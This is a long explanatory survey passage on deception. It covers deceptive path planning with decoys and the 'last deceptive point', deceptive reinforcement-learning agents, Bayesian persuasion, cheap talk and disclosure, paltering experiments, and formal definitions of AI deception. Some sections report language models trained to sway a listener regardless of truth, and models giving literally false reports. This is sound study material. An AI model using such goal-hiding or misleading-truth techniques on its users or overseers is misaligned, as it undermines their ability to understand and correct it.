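Entropy is highest when all goals are equally probable, at 1 bit for two goals and about 2.3 bits for five. When the driver is at the museum, the entropy is only 0.13 bits, but the observer is confident in the wrong goal, giving the museum a probability 0.96 higher than the bank's. When she is 4 kilometres from the bank on the road from the museum, the two goals are equally probable and the entropy is 1 bit. An observer who has to send a guard to one of the two buildings may then pick the right one by luck.

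Masters and Sardina call a step truthful if the real goal is strictly more probable than any other goal, and deceptive otherwise. Ambiguous steps therefore count as deceptive, a classification other researchers dispute.

### The last deceptive point

The driver has to end up at the bank, so the bank eventually becomes the most probable goal and stays that way. The last deceptive point of a path is the last point before this happens. She wants it as close to the bank as possible, because after it the observer's best guess about where she is going is correct.

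The formula for how close it can be uses three distances: a from the start to the real goal, b from the start to the decoy, and c between the two goals. Consider a point on the shortest route between the goals, at distance β from the real goal and c − β from the decoy. The goals are equally probable there if their cost differences are equal:

- β − a = (c − β) − b
- β = (c + a − b) / 2

For the bank and the museum, β = (6 + 10 − 8) / 2 = 4. Once the driver is less than 4 kilometres from the bank, the bank is the most probable goal whichever way she came. With several decoys, the smallest β is the limit. A grid may have no point at exactly this distance, and the last deceptive point is then further from the bank.

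The formula also shows which decoys are useful. If the museum were 12 kilometres from the start and still 6 from the bank, β would be only 2. If it lay directly beyond the bank on the same road, b would be 16 and β would be 0, so the driver could reach the bank before the observer could tell the two goals apart.

She can reach the 4-kilometre point by way of the museum, which makes the whole trip 14 kilometres. In open country she could instead drive straight to that point and turn there, for a total of 12.2 kilometres. Both routes have the same last deceptive point.

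Masters and Sardina compared such routes on 50 problems using maps from video games, with three decoys added to each. The percentages are the share of routes that were deceptive at each stage of the journey to the radius within which every route is truthful:

| Route | Average cost | 10% of the way | 50% of the way | 90% of the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | 215.9 | 78% | 40% | 22% |
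| Via the decoy | 375.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Straight to the tipping point | 245.2 | 92% | 76% | 62% |
| To the tipping point, avoiding truthful steps | 248.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A fully deceptive route was only 15 percent longer than the shortest one. The program took about a thousand times as long to find it as to find the route via the decoy, because it calculated the probabilities during the search, though it could have done so beforehand. Even the shortest routes were often deceptive early on, because the goals lay in similar directions.

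These results depend on an observer who does not expect deception and considers only the agent's current position. A person who saw the driver go past the museum would realise at once that it was not her goal, but the observer in the model continues to favour the museum until the driver reaches the 4-kilometre point.

### From routes to other tasks

The same idea works for tasks that do not involve travel. *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning* (Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2023) tested it on stacking blocks to spell words and on delivering packages by truck and plane, as well as on a grid with keys and locks. Some of its methods use landmarks, conditions that every plan for a goal must meet at some point, such as holding a particular key. A planner can first meet the landmarks that the real goal shares with a decoy, and leave those that only the real goal requires until last.

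They set ten problems of each kind, with three possible goals per problem, and ran the plans past a goal-recognition program that also looks for landmarks. The simplest deceptive method, which completes the decoy goal before turning to the real one, did about as well as the best landmark method:

| Task | Cost of cheapest plan | Share of it with real goal not ranked first | Cost via decoy | Share of it with real goal not ranked first |
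|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with keys | 6.8 | 31% | 14.0 | 83% |
| Stacking blocks | 8.0 | 33% | 17.7 | 79% |
| Delivering packages | 13.7 | 40% | 21.3 | 91% |

Deception raised plan cost much more here than on the game maps, roughly doubling it in two of the three tasks. Lower-cost plans generally misled the program less. Price and colleagues also describe an earlier method, by Anagha Kulkarni and colleagues, that starts with the same actions whichever goal is real and diverges only at the last possible moment. The observer therefore learns nothing from the shared actions, whatever goal-recognition method it uses.

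In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward, and its goal takes the form of a reward function. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, replace route costs with Q-values. Q(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts well afterwards. For each possible reward function, the observer adds up how far each action fell short of the best one:

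- Δ = the sum of Q(s, a) − (the highest Q-value available in s), over all actions so far

Δ is zero if the agent has acted perfectly for that reward function and negative otherwise. If all reward functions were equally likely at first, the probability of each is proportional to exp(Δ).

One ambiguity model considers only actions that make progress towards the real goal, and chooses the one that leaves the observer most uncertain about the goal, as measured by entropy. It also drops decoys that no longer make sense, since otherwise the agent zigzags between goals. A second model mixes the best action with actions that make little sense for any goal. This misled a goal-recognition program more, but some of its paths were over four times as long as the honest ones.

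The ambiguity model works less well when the agent has no map and must learn the Q-values from experience. Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, found that an agent that trains separately for each goal mostly explores the direct routes, so its estimates are poor for places along a deceptive path. Their agent, DEAM, learns about those places by behaving deceptively during training. Its paths were about 1.1 times as long as the shortest ones, compared with 1.6 times for the ambiguity model trained without a map.

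### Tests on people

Liu and colleagues showed 69 people parts of paths and asked them how likely each destination was. The participants knew that the agent might be hiding its destination. After a quarter of the path, their guesses were close to random. Overall, they identified the destinations of deceptive agents less reliably than those of the honest agent, and the deceptive agents hid their destinations better when there were five possibilities than when there were three. But with three possible destinations, people who had seen three quarters of a path were slightly more accurate for the ambiguity model, one of the deceptive agents, than for the honest agent.

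People were also less accurate than the program when the agent was honest. Early in the honest paths, they tended to favour a wrong destination. Liu and colleagues attribute this to people expecting a feint. If so, warning people about deception can make them misread an honest agent.

Chen, Savas and colleagues (2022), in *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation*, tested the effect of warning people about possible deception. Their 320 participants watched a team of agents that would split up between two of three locations. The team moved honestly, exaggerated its movement towards a decoy, or kept its destinations ambiguous. Half the participants were warned that the team might be deceiving them. Each participant's score depended on both correctness and confidence, and confident wrong answers lowered it.

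Both kinds of deception lowered scores, and exaggeration lowered them more. The warning made no consistent difference. Participants also recognised honest movement better when its goals were close to the start, and mirroring the map did not change this. Chen and colleagues conclude that people are biased towards nearby goals. The formula for β leaves out this bias because it gives all goals equal probability at first. It favours decoys far from the start, which people may find less convincing.

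### When the observer learns

A driver who makes the same detour to the museum every week will soon stop fooling observers. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, studied this with 400 trips on maps with five possible goals. The observer was a neural network already trained on honest shortest paths. On each trip, it saw roughly the first half of the path and guessed the goal. It then received the true goal and the rest of the path, and updated itself.

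The ambiguity model did well at first, because the observer had little experience of deceptive paths. But it took much the same path each time, so the observer soon learned to associate the early part of that path with the true goal. An agent that adjusted its behaviour after every trip also did worse over time, because it was responding to the observer's last guess, and the observer had learned more by the next trip.

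Cao and colleagues propose a method called Deceptive Meta Planning. The agent still adjusts after each trip, but after every second trip it also changes the starting point for these adjustments, so that later adjustments work better against an observer that is still learning. Throughout the 400 trips, the observer gave the true goal a lower probability with this method than with any of the other methods. The paths were slightly longer and became more varied over time.

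After each trip, the agent learned exactly what probability the observer had given each goal. Few agents would have this information in practice; a robber watching a cash van would not share it. Cao and colleagues also argue mathematically that the method accounts for how the observer will learn, but the version they tested leaves out some second-order terms to reduce computing time. The evidence that the method works therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

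### When the observer acts

So far the observer has only made guesses. If it acts on them, deception can succeed without helping the agent. Lewis and Miller tested this with a pirate who heads for whichever goal seems most probable and tries to catch the agent there. On grid maps, the pirate caught the honest agent in 64.5 percent of trials and DEAM in 54.0 percent. It caught the ambiguity model trained without a map in 79.5 percent, because that model's inefficient paths gave the pirate time to overtake it.

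Lewis and Miller found two ways deception backfired. A detour may make the real goal seem less probable without changing which goal seems most probable, so the pirate stays on course while the agent loses time. Or the pirate may be fooled by a decoy that lies on its way to the real goal. To avoid both problems, the agent would need to consider the pirate's position as well as its beliefs. Cao and colleagues repeated the test with their learning observer directing the pirate. Capture rates rose with experience for every method, but most slowly for their own.

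An observer can also mislead the agent it is watching. *Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings* (Cates, Kulkarni and Sreedharan, 2023) describes a thief who is after a diamond in a showroom with automatic doors. He thinks the doors open at random, but a hidden defender chooses which one opens and steers him towards a trap room. The defender predicts his moves with a model in which he usually, but not always, chooses the best action. A similar defender could protect a computer network by choosing which password an intruder's attack returns.

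The defender must stop before the thief becomes suspicious. Cates and colleagues assume that the thief compares the hypothesis that the doors work as he thought with the hypothesis that he understands nothing and could end up anywhere at each step. They look for the shortest sequence of events that the second hypothesis would explain better, and the defender must finish in fewer steps than that sequence takes.

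This test misses the suspicion in their example, where the same door keeps opening. If one of three doors opens at random each time, any particular sequence of k openings has probability (1/3)ᵏ, even if it is the same door every time. Under the second hypothesis the probability is (1/N)ᵏ, where N is the number of places in the showroom. This is smaller whenever N is greater than three, so in the model the repeated door never makes the thief suspicious. A real thief would probably think of a third hypothesis, that somebody is controlling the doors.

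On standard test problems, the defender reduced the attacker's expected gain whenever there was anything to gain and the program finished in time. The expected gain fell from 0.94 to 0.32 on the smallest of the simple grids and from 0.83 to 0.24 on the largest. In two other types of problem, the defender could guarantee a capture, mostly because few obstacles were in the way of the traps. These figures assume that the attacker suspects nothing.

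### Moving so that others can read the goal

It usually helps people who work with a robot to know what it is about to do. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties of a robot's motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what people expect once they know the goal, and legible if it lets them infer the goal early. The paper's experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict.

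For example, if the driver takes the direct road to the bank, the observer gives the bank a probability of 88 percent after 5 kilometres. If she instead bears away from the museum, after 5 kilometres she is 5.4 kilometres from the bank and 6.4 from the museum. The probability is then 95 percent, and the whole trip is only 0.4 kilometres longer. She can use the same formula to find this route as she used to hide her goal. The route is less predictable than the direct one but more legible.

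An agent can make its goal clearer by departing from the movement people expect, but it can go too far. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) limits how far a robot may depart from that movement. In tests with people new to such robots, legibility increased within this limit. Beyond it, the movement became confusing, and people were less confident that they knew what the robot was doing.

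Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, reports that predictable and legible motion improved people's performance on a task they shared with a robot, as well as their trust and comfort. The thesis also extends the model to deception. The robot can use the same calculation that makes its real target obvious to exaggerate its movement towards the wrong object.

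## Steering a listener with true information

Most of the observers in the path-planning models drew the wrong conclusions because they did not expect deception. A rational listener who knows what the speaker wants is harder to mislead, but the speaker can still influence what the listener does. How much influence the speaker has depends on whether they can choose in advance what evidence to produce, can only make claims that nobody can check, or can prove some facts and keep quiet about others.

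### Choosing the test

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge considers a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50 percent. (At exactly 50 percent she is indifferent, and the model assumes she then does what the prosecutor prefers.) The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. He decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full results.

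Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30 percent. The prosecutor does best with a test that flags every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| Result | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Cleared | 0 | 40 | 40 |

A flagged defendant is guilty with a probability of 30/60, or 50 percent, so the judge convicts all 60.

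The judge knows what the prosecutor wants and how often the test flags innocent people, and she correctly believes that half of the flagged defendants are guilty. Her belief that a defendant is guilty rises from 30 to 50 percent in 60 cases and falls to zero in the other 40, so it still averages 30 percent. Every test leaves this average unchanged, because a rational listener cannot expect evidence to move her belief in a particular direction on average. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is the only restriction, so any set of beliefs with the right average can be produced by some test.

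The prosecutor gains because the judge's decision changes only when her belief in a defendant's guilt reaches 50 percent. When the test clears a defendant, her belief in his guilt falls, but this doesn't hurt the prosecutor because she would have acquitted him without the test. He therefore flags as many innocent people as he can without making a flagged defendant more likely innocent than guilty. If only 10 percent of defendants were guilty, the same method would get 20 percent convicted. If more than half were guilty, the judge would convict everyone without a test, so the prosecutor would gain nothing from one.

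The judge gains nothing from the test. She decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, exactly as many as if she had acquitted everyone.

This works only if the prosecutor commits to the test and to reporting its result. If he could report whatever he liked, he would say the test had flagged every defendant. The judge would expect this, ignore him and acquit everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to real rules that provide some commitment. The US Supreme Court requires prosecutors to disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and leading medical journals accept only clinical trials that were registered before enrolling patients. Such rules make it harder to hide an unwelcome result, but they leave the speaker free to choose a test that suits him.

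The prosecutor also benefits from moving first, an advantage that *Information Bargaining* (2025) attributes to senders in general. If the judge could commit beforehand to convicting only on the basis of tests that never flag an innocent person, the prosecutor would choose a perfect test, since 30 convictions are better than none. The paper checks its argument with language models, but it uses only the two out of five whose answers agreed closely enough with published theory. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how listeners who follow the theory less closely would behave.

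### Persuasion with language models

Language models persuade with arguments, which have no known error rate. In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), one model writes a student's recommendation letter and another, acting as the recruiter, decides whether to accept the student. The method searches for better strategies for both models by changing their prompts. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), the persuader explains during the conversation how its message depends on the facts, instead of committing beforehand to a rule for what it will say. But unless something holds the persuader to this explanation, it is another claim the listener cannot check.

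In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025), models argued for positions on controversial claims to a listener, the small language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which chose one of seven stances. Stronger models, such as DeepSeek-R1, moved the listener further towards the target position. Reinforcement learning made a model with three billion parameters about as persuasive as much larger ones, and the improvement carried over to other listeners.

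To check whether the listener was a reasonable stand-in for a rational one, Cheng and You asked 45 people to review 149 of the conversations. They judged that the listener generally changed its mind in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. But the reward used in training depends only on the listener's final stance, so a false statement gets the same reward as a true one if it has the same effect on that stance. The results therefore show that models can learn to change a listener's stance, but not that they do it by choosing among true statements, as the prosecutor does.

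### Claims that nobody can check

Suppose a manager knows what share of a fund her project needs, and every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The director wants to grant exactly what the project needs, but she always wants 0.1 more. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the actual grant and the grant that person wants. She can say anything without penalty and he cannot check it, which economists call cheap talk.

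If the director took exact figures at face value, the manager would add 0.1 to hers. If he subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, she would add 0.2, and so on. He therefore cannot rely on exact figures, but he can rely on a rough statement that the need is "low" or "high". Let t be the point where her message changes:

- After "low", the director knows only that the need is between 0 and t, so he grants the midpoint, t/2.
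- After "high", he grants (1 + t)/2.
- A manager whose need is exactly t wants t + 0.1. She must be indifferent between the two messages, so t + 0.1 must lie halfway between the two grants: t + 0.1 = (2t + 1)/4.
- This gives t = 0.3, with grants of 0.15 and 0.65.

The manager reports honestly because the two grants are far apart. If she needs 0.25, she would like 0.35. That is closer to the low grant of 0.15 than to the high grant of 0.65, so she says "low" even though she will get less than she needs.

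Three messages are impossible with this bias. By the same reasoning, each interval must be longer than the one before by four times the bias, or 0.4, so three intervals would have lengths ℓ, ℓ + 0.4 and ℓ + 0.8, which add up to more than 1. With a bias of 0.25 or more, even two messages are impossible and the manager can convey nothing. Whatever the bias, one possible outcome is babbling, in which the director ignores what the manager says and she has no reason to say anything informative.

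Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that under standard assumptions the speaker in effect only ever reports an interval. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof that such outcomes exist and gave a correct one, leaving the theorem unchanged.

The manager's bias does not get her a larger grant on average. She receives 0.15 in 30 percent of cases and 0.65 in the other 70 percent, for an average of 0.5, which is what the director would have granted without hearing from her. Her expected loss is about 0.041, compared with 0.093 if she conveyed nothing. Her freedom to exaggerate hurts her, because her expected loss would be only 0.01 if she could commit to reporting her exact need.

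Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave the speaker's role in this game to eight language models. The models typically stated the true value plus their bias instead of using intervals. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5 percent of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (full information), their messages scored an average of about 0.82 when the bias was 0.12, whereas the most informative outcome in the theory scores 0.18. The average excludes one model that often broke the required format. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

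These reports were literally false, but they misled nobody because the receiver was a statistical program that had learned what each number usually meant and could subtract the bias.

When told how many intervals to use, the four reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20 to 99 percent of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four models almost never did. In another test, the models were told to use an impossibly high number of intervals, and only Gemini 3.5 Flash regularly stated correct ones instead, in 9 to 35 percent of its messages. The other reasoning models may have been reproducing a known formula without checking whether it applied.

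Against this receiver, plain reporting gave the speaker a lower loss than using intervals would have. The experiment therefore does not show that the models would be honest if honesty increased their loss.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that people in laboratory versions of the game also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites evidence that listeners trust messages too much, even when they know the speaker's incentives.

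### Facts that a speaker can withhold but not fake

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, studied speakers who can prove what they know or stay silent, but cannot lie. Suppose a product's quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, each equally likely, and only the seller knows which. She can prove the quality at no cost, and she wants the buyer's estimate to be as high as possible. The buyer knows all this except the quality itself.

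If every seller stayed silent, the buyer would estimate 3. Sellers with a quality of 4 or 5 would do better to prove it, which changes what silence means:

| Quality of sellers who are still silent | Buyer's estimate after silence | Sellers who would now rather disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | None |

More and more sellers disclose their quality until only the worst seller has no reason to speak, and the buyer correctly takes silence to mean a quality of 1. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) summarizes this result as "skepticism toward silence forces full revelation".

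*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) describes two conditions under which the unravelling stops early. One is that disclosure is costly. Suppose proof costs the seller 0.75, in the same units as the buyer's estimate. A seller with a quality of 2 would be left with 1.25 after proving it, so she does better to stay silent and let the buyer estimate 1.5.

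The other is that the buyer doubts whether the seller knows the quality. Suppose half of all sellers do not know it and so cannot prove anything. Sellers who know their quality is 1 or 2 can then stay silent and be mistaken for sellers who do not know. The buyer's best estimate of a silent seller's quality is about 2.6, so a seller with a quality of 3 still discloses it but one with a quality of 2 does not. This estimate is right on average but too high for the sellers who are hiding their quality.

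In the paper's own model, senders can prove how recent their information is. Very old observations differ so little in value that any cost of proof, however small, prevents full disclosure. *Verification Required* (2026), which develops a way to test language-model agents in strategic communication, notes that unravelling also depends on how easily the listener can check the evidence.

The prosecutor's results depend heavily on the rules. If he knows who is guilty but can only make claims that nobody can check, the judge learns nothing, because the prosecutor would say "guilty" in every case. If he can prove guilt or innocence, he proves guilt whenever he can, and the judge treats silence as a sign of innocence.

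| What the prosecutor can do | Share of defendants convicted |
|---|---|
| Make claims that nobody can check | 0% |
| Prove what he knows or withhold it | 30% |
| Commit to a test whose result he must report | 60% |

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication would give the prosecutor more than he gets by committing to a test. They also show that he need not report every result, as long as the judge knows which test he ran and he cannot falsify the result. She then treats a missing result as one that clears the defendant, and he still gets 60 percent of defendants convicted.

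### Listeners who are not suspicious enough

Unravelling requires listeners to assume the worst about silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with people playing a simple disclosure game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. They withheld more if they expected receivers to react mildly to silence, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, in both their actions and their stated beliefs.

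In the seller example, if the buyer makes this mistake and estimates a quality of 2.5 after silence, sellers with a quality of 1 or 2 stay silent. Their average quality is 1.5, so the buyer overestimates it by one point, even though no seller has said anything false.

People can probably learn what silence means if they regularly find out what the other side was hiding. Someone who rarely buys a house or a used car gets few chances to learn this way.

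### Misleading truths

A speaker can also mislead by saying something true. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) give the example of a negotiator who expects flat sales next year but, when asked about them, replies that sales have grown consistently for the past ten years. They call this paltering and treat it as a form of deception, though not everyone would agree.

In a survey of 184 executives on a negotiation course, 52 percent said they misled others with true statements in some or most of their negotiations. The figure was 57 percent for failing to correct a mistaken belief and 21 percent for outright lies. These figures are self-reported, and people may not want to admit to such behaviour.

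One of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, has since faced accusations of data fraud over other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators report who collected the data for their joint work, three of her four co-authors on this paper say she was involved in collecting the data for the survey of executives but not for the other studies. The fourth says he does not know. Rogers has posted the survey data online.

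In one experiment, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Some participants chose between the truth and a lie, and others between the truth and a true but misleading reply about how well the car ran. The truth gave a 30 percent chance of a sale, the misleading reply 60 percent and the lie 80 percent. Although the lie was more likely to sell the car, 55 percent of those who could choose it did, compared with 71 percent of those who could choose the misleading reply. People also rated the misleading reply as more ethical than the lie.

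This suggests that lying has a drawback for the speaker even when nobody will find out. Cheap-talk models leave out this drawback, and models of verifiable disclosure rule out lying altogether. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* examines the case in between, in which people can lie but lying has this drawback.

Another experiment tested how misleading truths affect their targets. Eighty students played the owners of a property that was worth much more for commercial development than for housing. They negotiated face to face with trained buyers who secretly planned commercial development. When a seller asked about this, the buyer admitted it, said that the plan was residential, or replied along the lines of "We have only ever developed residential property before." The sellers then wrote down the lowest price they would accept, and afterwards learned the truth:

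| Buyer's answer | Lowest price accepted | Sellers who thought the plan was commercial | Honesty rating after the truth came out (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | $53.6 million | 92% | 6.0 |
| Misleading truth | $46.5 million | 8% | 3.0 |
| Lie | $45.2 million | 3% | 2.3 |

The misleading truth and the lie did not differ significantly on any of these measures. Before sellers learned the truth, they trusted all the buyers about equally.

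The sellers could have been more suspicious. A buyer who planned to build housing had good reason to say so, since that would have lowered the price. This buyer answered a question about his plans with a fact about his past, so he was in effect silent about the plans. The sellers, like many of the receivers in the disclosure experiment, did not ask why they had not been given a direct answer. The listeners in the belief models described earlier cannot ask this either.

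In another experiment, 98 pairs of people negotiated over a similar property in an online chat. The researchers told some buyers to mislead with true statements and others to answer honestly. Among the pairs that reached a deal, the buyers told to mislead made about $1.6 million more profit. But 15 percent of their negotiations failed, compared with 2 percent for the buyers told to be honest. With failed negotiations included, the two groups' average profits were almost the same. When the researchers compared buyers by what they had actually said, the difference in failure rates was no longer significant.

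Buyers told to mislead rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, but the sellers rated it at 2.8 once they knew the truth. Rogers and colleagues attribute the gap to speakers focusing on whether their statement was true while targets focus on the false impression it gave. Even among buyers told to answer honestly, 20 percent gave misleading truths.

How people judge a true but misleading answer also depends on the question asked. In the last experiment, participants imagined selling a car with engine trouble and giving such an answer. In both versions, the buyer said he assumed the engine had problems. Participants rated themselves as less ethical if he had also asked whether he was right than if he had asked only about dents.

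## What separates informing, concealing and deceiving

The property buyers misled sellers with true statements, and A distracted C before peeking into the box. Whether either act counts as deception depends on how deception is defined. Under the usual definition, an agent deceives another by intentionally causing it to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not share. Philosophers dispute almost every part of it, and James Mahon reviews their arguments in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008).

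### Success, intention and evidence

Deceiving someone requires actually giving them a false belief, whereas lying does not. If A says "tails" and C does not believe her, she has lied to him but not deceived him. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner who believes his comrade is hiding with cousins tries to mislead his guards by saying that the comrade is in the cemetery. By chance the comrade is there, and the guards arrest him. The prisoner lied, but he gave the guards a true belief. Alexander and Sherwin, in *Deception in Morality and Law*, drop the requirement of success and define deception as words or conduct intended to produce false beliefs. Their definition is suited to judging the speaker, while the usual one is suited to judging what happened to the listener.

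Many philosophers hold that deception requires intention. Otherwise, a white object that looks red in a certain light would deceive everyone who saw it, and an honest speaker would deceive anyone who misunderstood an ambiguous remark. In one of Mahon's examples, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means the author C. S. Lewis. Thomas Carson uses "mislead" for causing a false belief, whether or not on purpose, and "deceive" only for doing so on purpose. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, however, accept in a 1977 paper that people can deceive by accident.

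The traditional wording is stricter than the usual definition because it requires the deceiver to know or believe that the target's new belief is false. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. He has deceived her about the bridge under the usual definition, because he does not share her belief, but not under the traditional wording. Even under the traditional wording, though, he has presumably deceived her about his own knowledge, since she presumably believes that he knows something about the bridge and he knows that he does not.

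Some ways of giving a person a false belief do not seem to be deception. If Andrew makes Ben believe in vampires by operating on his brain, he has not deceived Ben. He does deceive Ben if he writes a book that pretends to prove that vampires exist, and Ben reads it and believes it. Mahon therefore adds the condition that a deceiver must produce the evidence on which the target bases the false belief.

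People can deceive others with true statements or with actions alone. A householder who wants to catch a thief can pack a bag as if for a holiday. In an old joke, Pavel truthfully tells Trofim, who distrusts him, that he is going to Pinsk, expecting Trofim to conclude that he is going to Minsk. Cross (2021) argues in *Deception by topic choice* that even the choice of a topic can deceive people when nobody makes a false claim about it. Nightly news reports about burglary, for instance, could lead viewers to overestimate how common it is.

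### Lying and misleading

Under the traditional definition, people lie when they say something they believe to be false and intend the listener to believe it. Carson's counterexample is a student who cheated and denies it to the dean. The student knows that the dean knows he is guilty, but also that the dean punishes only students who confess. He therefore denies cheating to avoid punishment, without intending the dean to believe him. Carson still calls the denial a lie, because the student warrants its truth, meaning that he implicitly promises or guarantees that it is true.

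Carson holds that a speaker lies only if he guarantees that what he says is true. He imagines two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate the highest price they would pay, each knowing that the other does the same. Neither is lying, because neither guarantees his statements. Mahon points out in his survey that the same reasoning seems to imply that the student did not lie, since the dean already knows the truth. Carson had made a similar objection to Chisholm and Feehan's definition, which implies that a notoriously dishonest person cannot lie to people who distrust him.

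Misleading someone with the truth may be better than lying, because speakers guarantee only what they say and the listener adds the false conclusion. Participants in the used-car experiment may have reasoned this way when they rated the misleading reply as more ethical than the lie.

Jennifer Saul rejects this view in her book *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012). In one of her examples, George wants to kill Frieda, who has a severe peanut allergy, so he cooks her dinner in peanut oil. She asks whether he has put any peanuts in it. He could truthfully say that he hasn't, or he could lie and say that the meal is safe for her. Saul finds it absurd to think that the true reply would make his action any better. She allows for exceptions in special settings such as courtrooms, and she thinks the choice between lying and misleading can reveal something about a speaker's character. The property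 experiment fits her view, since misleading truths lowered the sellers' prices about as much as lies did.

### Silence and ignorance

Chisholm and Feehan distinguish eight kinds of deception. Four involve doing something, and four involve letting something happen:

| Effect on the target | By acting | By letting it happen |
|---|---|---|
| Gains a false belief | Telling a lie that the target believes | Letting someone believe a news story you know to be false |
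| Keeps a false belief | Hiding the evidence against it | Not correcting a child who believes in Santa Claus |
| Loses a true belief | Distracting a forgetful person so that he forgets it for good | Not protecting him from such a distraction |
| Fails to gain a true belief | Hiding the newspaper page that reports a distant earthquake | Not mentioning the earthquake |

Deception is called positive if the target ends up with a false belief and negative if the target only lacks a true one.

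Mahon doubts that negative deception is deception at all. Someone who thinks the capital of Estonia is Riga is mistaken, since it is Tallinn, but someone who has no idea what it is is only ignorant. Hiding the newspaper page leaves its reader ignorant of the earthquake without giving her a mistaken belief, unless she takes the lack of news as a sign that nothing happened. In that case she ends up with a false belief, like the viewers who missed the gorilla and concluded that there was none.

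In *Shedding Light on Keeping People in the Dark*, Fallis (2020) defines keeping someone in the dark about P as intentionally causing that person not to have a true belief that P. Earlier philosophers had defined it in terms of concealing or withholding information. Fallis objects that these are only some of the ways to keep someone in the dark, and that definitions based on them leave out clear examples.

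Deceiving people about something is one way to keep them ignorant of it. *Is Making People Ignorant as Bad as Deceiving Them?* describes James Clapper, then the US Director of National Intelligence, as lying to Congress to keep the public ignorant of government surveillance. Asked whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans, he answered, "No, sir." Clapper has said he made a mistake and did not lie.

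### A definition for artificial agents

It is hard to establish what a program believes or intends. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) therefore defines belief and intention by what an agent does and what it would have done in other circumstances. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definitions. In them, S is the possible deceiver, T is the target and φ is a statement. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation.

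- T believes φ if T acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.
- S intends an outcome if S would be content with a different policy once that outcome was guaranteed to happen anyway.
- S deceives T about φ if S intentionally causes T's decision, T believes φ, φ is false, and S does not believe φ.

The test for intention separates aims from side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car, even though he knows he will. Means to an end also count as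 intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to acquire the beans, because it would skip that step if it were sure to have them.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition of deception with a war game between S and T. S has a 90 percent chance of being strong and is otherwise weak. Only S knows which. S either defends its position or retreats, and T sees which it does before deciding whether to attack. T scores 1 for attacking a weak S or sparing a strong one, and 0 otherwise. S scores 2 if T does not attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

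Suppose T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S then scores 1 by retreating and 2 by defending, so S always defends. T has no reason to change its policy either, because sparing an S that defends is the right choice 90 percent of the time. When S is weak and defends, all the conditions for deception hold:

- T believes that S is strong. It does not attack, just as if it had observed that S was strong, and it would have attacked if it had observed that S was weak.
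- S intends T not to attack. If T were certain not to attack, a weak S would retreat and score 3.
- S does not believe that it is strong.

S deceives T here without saying anything. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) point out in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* that deception in this sense does not require lying.

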